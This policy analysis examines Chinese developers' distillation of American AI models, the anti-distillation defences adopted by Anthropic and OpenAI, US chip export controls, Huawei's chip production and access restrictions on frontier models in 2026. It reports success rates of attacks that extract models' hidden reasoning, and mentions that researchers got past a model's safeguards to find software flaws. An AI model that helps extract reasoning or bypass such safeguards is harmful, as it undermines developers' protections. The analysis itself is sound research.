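DeepSeek wanted Claude's reasoning, grading and politically safe answers to sensitive questions. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted its skill at coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

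Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
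| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them became training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. However, the count leaves out conversations that developers bought from resellers, as SenseTime allegedly did.

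OpenAI made a similar complaint on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

The US government has made the strongest claim. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six developers of distilling American models on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company can distill on a large scale without depending on it.

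The agencies were also careless about dates. Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Some evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than from the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that many researchers had openly described the practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). For example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in Chinese and English for one of Alibaba's models. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

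Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. After the September accusations, China warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

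Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Anthropic's attributions rely on private account and network data, so outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls. But the Chinese papers make it hard to doubt that distillation is widespread, and the dispute is mainly about how much it helps.

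### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

The three minimum figures from February add up to 16.55 million exchanges. The number of useful tokens in each exchange is a guess, which Interconnects puts at 10,000 to 25,000. That could be too high for coding agents, which resend the same files and earlier messages with each request, so the table also includes a lower figure. The table compares the totals with the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining and the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an American open model.

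| Useful tokens per exchange | Total | Share of K2-Horizon's pretraining | Compared with Olmo 3's examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 17 billion | 0.1% | 0.8 times |
| 10,000 | 166 billion | 1.1% | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 414 billion | 2.7% | 21 times |

The exchanges therefore yielded very little data by pretraining standards but a lot by post-training standards. MiniMax collected nearly four-fifths of it. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share was only 1.5 billion tokens. Interconnects reasonably expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

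The September figures weaken the argument that the volumes are small. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times its February total, though some of that may have been customer traffic. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number used to pretrain K2-Horizon. Anthropic later said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which suggests that totals of this size are realistic. Its count may include prompts as well as Claude's replies, however.

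### What does a student gain?

Distillation can work with little data. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. The student model also outperformed models trained only by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek ran a larger experiment when it released R1. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to reason like R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores on two mathematics tests and a science test:

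| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation evidently works much better for some skills than others. A model distilled from R1, with a fifth as many active parameters, came within five points of R1 on MATH but was 22 points behind it on GPQA.

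Epoch AI also considered Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of several reasons. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a wide range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

Anthropic has since measured how much the hidden reasoning adds. In an experiment that 许 describes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point difference is larger than the seven-point gap that CAISI measured between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same test.

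OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in cybersecurity. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that both groups of student models started from the same base model, which makes the comparison fair.

Both companies want to justify hiding their models' reasoning, so independent replications would be valuable. These comparisons also leave out the alternative that matters most for the lag, a student model given more training of its own instead of help from American models.

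### Is it the main reason China is close?

A US official quoted by Reuters said the US government believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The fullest case against Washington's view comes from people who use distillation themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a personal blog essay by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason without one, though less efficiently. The essay adds that American companies "distil" too, by paying experts billions of dollars to solve problems and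 write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts as well, but copying a model is cheaper.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that distilled examples now contribute less to the final model because developers do far more reinforcement learning than they used to. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that a smaller open one sometimes works better. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because K3 came out the month after it. According to the government's advisory, Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but Lambert's timing argument is persuasive, at least for the bulk of K3's training.

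The measured lag is consistent with both sides' views. By a rough calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have taken about 20 months to match GPT-5 if it had relied only on progress shared by the whole field, but it came close in eight and a half. A threefold efficiency gain from distillation would equal about a year of shared progress, enough to explain the difference. A threefold gain from DeepSeek's own methods, or some combination of the two, would also explain it.

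Alibaba's models provide a weak test of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen 3.6 came out in April, before the 151 million exchanges from May to July. Those exchanges could have contributed more to Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August. That model scored 1 to 3.5 points higher on the ECI than Qwen3.7-Max had in May, a rate of improvement no faster than the frontier's usual pace. So the largest campaign Anthropic has measured didn't produce an obvious jump in general capability, though it may have improved particular skills or kept Alibaba from falling further behind.

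Distillation probably puts Chinese developers months ahead of where they would be without it, but less than a year. A threefold saving would gain them a full year only if all of it lasted through later training, and Lambert gives good reasons to think some of it doesn't. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes well beyond the evidence.

### Can the new defences slow it down?

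In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* said new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. Automatic filters block attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic says they block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and started charging for blocked requests.

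OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

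These measures have drawbacks. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong.

Large percentage cuts may also leave distillers with enough examples. If Anthropic's reduction applied to all 190 million exchanges in its September report, between 1.9 and 19 million would remain, while DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to teach the Qwen models. OpenAI's figures look more discouraging for distillers. At a 0.9% success rate, collecting 800,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 90 million attempts, compared with 1.5 million at 54%. Real attackers may do better or worse than the six attack models OpenAI used.

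Distillers can also change which model they extract from. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable 5 because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A fall in extraction from Claude therefore doesn't show how much total extraction has fallen.

Both companies measure how much text gets out, but not how much the defences weaken models trained on it. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one base model: one without a teacher, one on text collected before the new defences, and one on text collected with the same effort afterwards. They would then give all three the same large amount of reinforcement learning and score them on private tests. If the copy without a teacher caught up, Lambert and other sceptics would be largely right. If the copy trained on the older text stayed well ahead, the defences should slow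 Chinese developers down.

A test on real models will take longer, because developers can keep using text they collected before October. Researchers could compare how far Chinese models lagged before and after the change, but chip shortages affect the same companies and could equally explain the delays to Chinese releases in November. A more informative comparison would be between developers that relied heavily on American models and others that had similar amounts of compute but relied on them less. However, it is hard to find out how much each developer relied on them, because Anthropic and OpenAI can count only the campaigns they detect.

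## Have export controls held China back?

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, but it is much harder to tell how many months this has delayed Chinese developers. For most of the past four years, the controls had large gaps. Nvidia could legally sell weaker chips to China, Chinese companies could rent restricted ones in other countries, and smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand more into China. In November 2026, the United States set out to end most such rentals, so the evidence should improve over the next year.

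### Four years of rules and reversals

The first controls date from 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and limited sales of chipmaking equipment, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the rules, and it soon had to fix a weakness in them. The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the Bureau for relying on link speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

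A year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted powerful chips regardless of how fast they connect to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak speed. In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

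Policy then changed direction several times. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "AI Diffusion Rule". It would have required licences for chip sales worldwide, with limits that varied by group of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

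The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed in July to grant licences. By then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The next reversal involved a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, with case-by-case review of applications. One condition limited shipments of a chip to China to half of those to American customers.

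Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

Some of China's chip shortage is its own government's choice. Many of the chips approved for export never reached Chinese data centres. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The number looks high, since 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter. If it is right, Beijing was keeping out almost a third as much compute as China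 had at the end of 2025.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy restricted chips in any country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance on 31 May. But they could rent the same chips without one, for example from a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close that gap.

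The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre will give certain companies a large amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such companies.

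"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

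That is a low limit for a frontier developer. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to match the computation in the final training run of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Renting 700 chips at each of ten data centres to stay under the limit would do little to help, because the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one, and unconnected sites would be little use for a single training run.

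Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Existing rentals could therefore continue in early December, although some suppliers had already pulled back.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

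Two gaps remain. The licence requirement doesn't apply to recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which could matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so enforcement depends on data centre operators knowing what their customers are running. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build them there and use them from abroad. A bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

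The rule threatens a large part of China's compute supply. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate from Hutong Research that overseas data centres provide about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas compute to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule works, it will mainly prevent that growth.

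### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. If the other sources add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips could be anywhere from less than a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

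Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers look for chips that seem to be missing. Nanos and colleagues compare shipments from the countries that build AI servers with the chips they can find in data centres outside China, and consistently find more chips in the shipments than in the data centres. Smuggling could explain the difference, but the missing chips could also be in warehouses or in data centres the researchers don't know about.

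Trade statistics provide a separate check. Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25 differ by $3.2 billion, and Nanos and colleagues find that servers on such routes have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, equivalent to 64,000 H100s if they were from Nvidia's Hopper generation or about 160,000 if they were Blackwells. The Malaysian gap could therefore account for between a tenth and a quarter of Epoch's median, and the rest would have to come through other channels or go unrecorded.

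Nanos and colleagues also report that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. That ratio greatly exaggerates illegal sales. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia creates a mismatch even if the sale is legal. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no export licence.

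Their more useful figure is about $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. By the same arithmetic, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents if all were Blackwells. Smuggling in 2026 alone could have come close to Epoch's median estimate for all earlier years combined. This figure is more likely too high than too low, because some of the servers were probably ordinary ones.

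### What Huawei can make

China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI forecast in September that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power would be wider, with 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch's range.

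#### Memory

The main limit in 2026 is memory. Huawei can't legally buy enough HBM abroad, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch's forecast breaks down like this:

| Ascend chip | Number | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 0.5 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM | 0.8 |
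| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 |

(Epoch doesn't give the 0.8 for the 910C, but its total implies it.)

About a third of these chips, with more than two-fifths of the computing power, depend on foreign HBM. Huawei had stockpiled this memory by the end of 2024, around the time the Bureau restricted it, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The memory controls should therefore have their full effect on Huawei only from 2027. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes that year, Epoch expects its output to reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

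#### Manufacturing process

The second limit is how finely China can print circuits. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

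Defects also limit the size of the chip. If they fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly:

working share = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Huawei's newer chip, the 950, has a lower peak speed than the older 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei relies mainly on SMIC for the 950. The 910C has two dies of 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses dies of 400 square millimetres. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies because smaller ones are less likely to contain a defect. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 26% of the larger ones.

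Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's for some uses than these figures suggest. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more when a model is writing its answer. Nvidia's better software keeps it somewhat further ahead than the memory comparison implies.

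### What the Horinger data centre shows

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is an example of Chinese chips used at scale. It held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch based the estimate on company disclosures, the efficiency of Huawei's chips, and satellite images of cooling equipment, which show roughly how much heat the buildings can remove. The site grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch projects 141,000 by early 2028.

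The largest American site, Colossus 2, is about 14 times the size of Horinger. If Horinger's chips reached 40% of peak speed, which is optimistic for Huawei, the whole site would need about 24 days to do as much computation as GPT-5's training required. Matching Grok 4's training would take six months, compared with about two weeks at Colossus 2. A developer with only Horinger could train a strong model, but it would have much less computing power left for experiments and customers.

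Huawei's chips also make that capacity more expensive and less energy-efficient. Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Nvidia's GB200 provides about 1,200. Epoch estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A new cluster of GB200s would cost roughly $37,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. These figures are rough, but they suggest that China pays about twice as much and uses two and a half times the power for the same peak speed.

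### Can many weaker chips replace fewer strong ones?

A developer can make up for weaker chips by getting enough of them to work together. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, with links fast enough for them to share work on one model. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 GB200 chips in one rack. Each 910C counts as 0.8 H100-equivalents and each GB200 as 2.53, so Huawei's system has about 307 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's about 182.

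Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as powerful, although each of its chips is less than a third as fast. Its chips have 49 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold more than 30 copies of Kimi K3's compressed weights. Epoch says linking chips together is arguably Huawei's most competitive area.

Joining more chips together has made individual Chinese clusters much more useful, and regulators underestimated this approach in the early export rules. But it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Each Huawei CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system, and joining chips together doesn't raise Huawei's 2026 output above 880,000 H100-equivalents.

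### Have Chinese labs slowed down?

In November 2026, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases, usually six months, to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

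Only Z.ai's delay has already happened, and the new rule didn't cause it. One of Reuters' sources attributed it partly to American companies' measures against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and release it by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The 12-month forecast for Moonshot assumes the worst case, a complete loss of overseas compute. The rule allows licences, and Moonshot could try to rent more chips in China, but renting there would be difficult. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they own data centres in China, while Moonshot and MiniMax would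 have to rent from these rivals.

If Moonshot's releases each brought the same improvement as before but came half as often, the company would progress half as fast. A company that had kept pace with the frontier would then fall another six months behind every year. The actual effect could be smaller, since a model that takes a year to develop should improve more on its predecessor than one that takes six months.

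Larger companies have given similar warnings in public. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule could make a future model take longer to develop and "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company could scale back its long-term target for data centres. Companies that need investors don't usually exaggerate their problems, though executives can have reasons to blame outside events for delays.

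### The dispute over whether controls work

Supporters of the controls argue that they have kept China short of chips. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025 even though it could sell only weakened chips there for part of the year, so Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more without the controls. If they had received a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have gained 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales give China chips it couldn't otherwise get and so help it build better frontier models.

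Prices also suggest that the limits are restricting Chinese buyers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million by early November. The Business Times reports that outside China, the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A rule that cuts some buyers off from a market should have this effect, though a single 7% fall could have other causes.

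Critics reply that scarcity hasn't stopped China from keeping up. Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the American frontier in July 2026, almost four years after the first controls. DeepSeek's models came close to American ones with far less training compute. Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Huawei's output is set to nearly double in 2026, and Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

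DeepSeek's efficiency is weaker evidence against export controls than it looks. A developer that does well with few chips would normally do better with more, and American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods on larger clusters. DeepSeek also achieved its early success with Nvidia H800 chips, which the first version of the controls allowed.

The argument that the controls have spurred China's chip industry is stronger, but the benefits to China will come late. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, more advanced than the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the controls were meant to hold China. Three years later, SMIC's processes are still in the 5-to-7-nanometre class, and Epoch expects them to stay there until at least the end of the decade. China was already pursuing chip self-sufficiency long before 2022, so the controls are responsible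 only for the extra effort. Epoch's forecasts suggest that this effort won't replace the missing Nvidia chips before 2030.

#### Why the lag can't settle it

The dispute is about how far behind China would have been without the controls, which is hard to infer from the measured lag. By a rough calculation, if shared progress cuts the compute needed for a given score about threefold a year, a developer with half as much compute as its rival would reach the same score about seven and a half months later.

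China's average lag since 2023 has been about seven months. That is roughly what one would expect if Chinese developers were as good as American ones and the controls had halved their compute, but the lag would be the same if the controls had made no difference and Chinese developers were seven months behind for other reasons. Distillation could also have hidden the effect of a chip shortage by shortening the lag.

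The lag through mid-2026 also shows only how Chinese companies did under controls with large gaps. They trained their models partly on H800s, smuggled chips and rented Blackwells, so their success is little evidence of what they could do without those chips. But if hundreds of thousands of chips got through, supporters can't claim that the controls held China back as much as the written rules suggest.

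#### What would settle it

The best test is likely to come after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period ends. Moonshot and MiniMax depend more on rented compute than Alibaba and Tencent do. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall further behind the other two over the following year, and by more than they did before the rule. American measures against distillation should distort this comparison less than most. Anthropic attributed over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July 2026, so losing distilled data should, if anything, hurt Alibaba more.

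If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and Chinese models began to improve faster six months to a year later, that would be good evidence that a lack of chips had been slowing them down. If the models improved no faster with the chips, the critics' case would be much stronger.

Huawei's output in 2027 will test the argument that export controls speed up the growth of China's domestic chip industry. By then Huawei should have used up its stockpile of foreign memory, so its production will depend mostly on memory from Chinese manufacturers and smugglers. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output will be around 1% of Nvidia's. If it is well above that without a surge in smuggled memory, that would show that the controls had helped create a serious competitor sooner than expected.

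## What can countries without a frontier developer do?

A country without a frontier developer is very unlikely to train a model that keeps up with the leaders. But it can run an open-weight model about half a year behind them for a few million dollars a year. That would keep essential services going if foreign companies cut off the country's access to their models. An open-weight model wouldn't replace the strongest models, which American companies limited to selected partners several times in 2026, sometimes because the US government told them to.

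### Chips outside the United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's future, puts Europe's share of the world's AI data-centre power at about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

Even 5% may be too high by now. The forecast starts from about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that this grows about 2.2-fold a year, which gives about 66 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It expects Europe to have only about 2 gigawatts by then, or about 3% of the total.

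Several other countries have plans for very large sites:

| Country | Announced sites of a gigawatt or more |
| --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Japan, Australia and Malaysia have plans for sites of several hundred megawatts. Some of these projects may never be built. If all the sites in the table were running in 2031, they would account for about 6% of the 370 gigawatts of capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide by then. Europe would have about the same share.

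Most countries have no such plans. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) found AI chips for rent from public clouds in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which leaves about 160 countries with none. Only 24 had chips suited to training, and the other nine could only run finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

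The study counted locations, which are a poor measure of capacity. The European Union had 27 of the 132 locations and the United States had 26, although the United States has many times as much compute. The study also counted only public clouds, so it left out private clusters and government supercomputers.

### Whose chips are they?

Hawkins and her colleagues separate three questions: whether the chips are in the country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. An American company's data centre in Germany that uses Nvidia chips counts as German on the first question and American on the other two.

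Ownership matters because the US government can regulate American suppliers wherever their chips are. Brazil's planned sites, for example, may need American licences for their chips under the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad.

Many national projects also rely on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, which found that about 70% of the "sovereign AI" projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. American companies also sell their own "sovereign AI" products. A Stanford study reported by CIO Dive found that OpenAI's version might improve local access to its models but gives the customer no further control over the underlying systems.

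### Which models did companies withhold in 2026?

| Model | Release | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | About 50 organisations, and about 150 more from June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Everyone for three days, nobody until 1 July, then everyone again |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A few partners for three days, nobody for two weeks, then some American organisations |
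| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies at first |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Approved partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its partners in Project Glasswing used the model to find flaws in their own code. The 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times named 14 of those countries, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, and said the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the list. Most of the members named were companies,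 so the government of a listed country didn't necessarily have access.

#### The June order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

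The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, the order kept allies from using an American model because of something a Chinese model available to them could also do.

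The US government made no exception for allies at first. ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (Reuters, via CNA, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

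#### Approval of customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as the Commerce Department's letter. The government had approved each of the 20 or so companies that could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and that this shouldn't become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from partners abroad.

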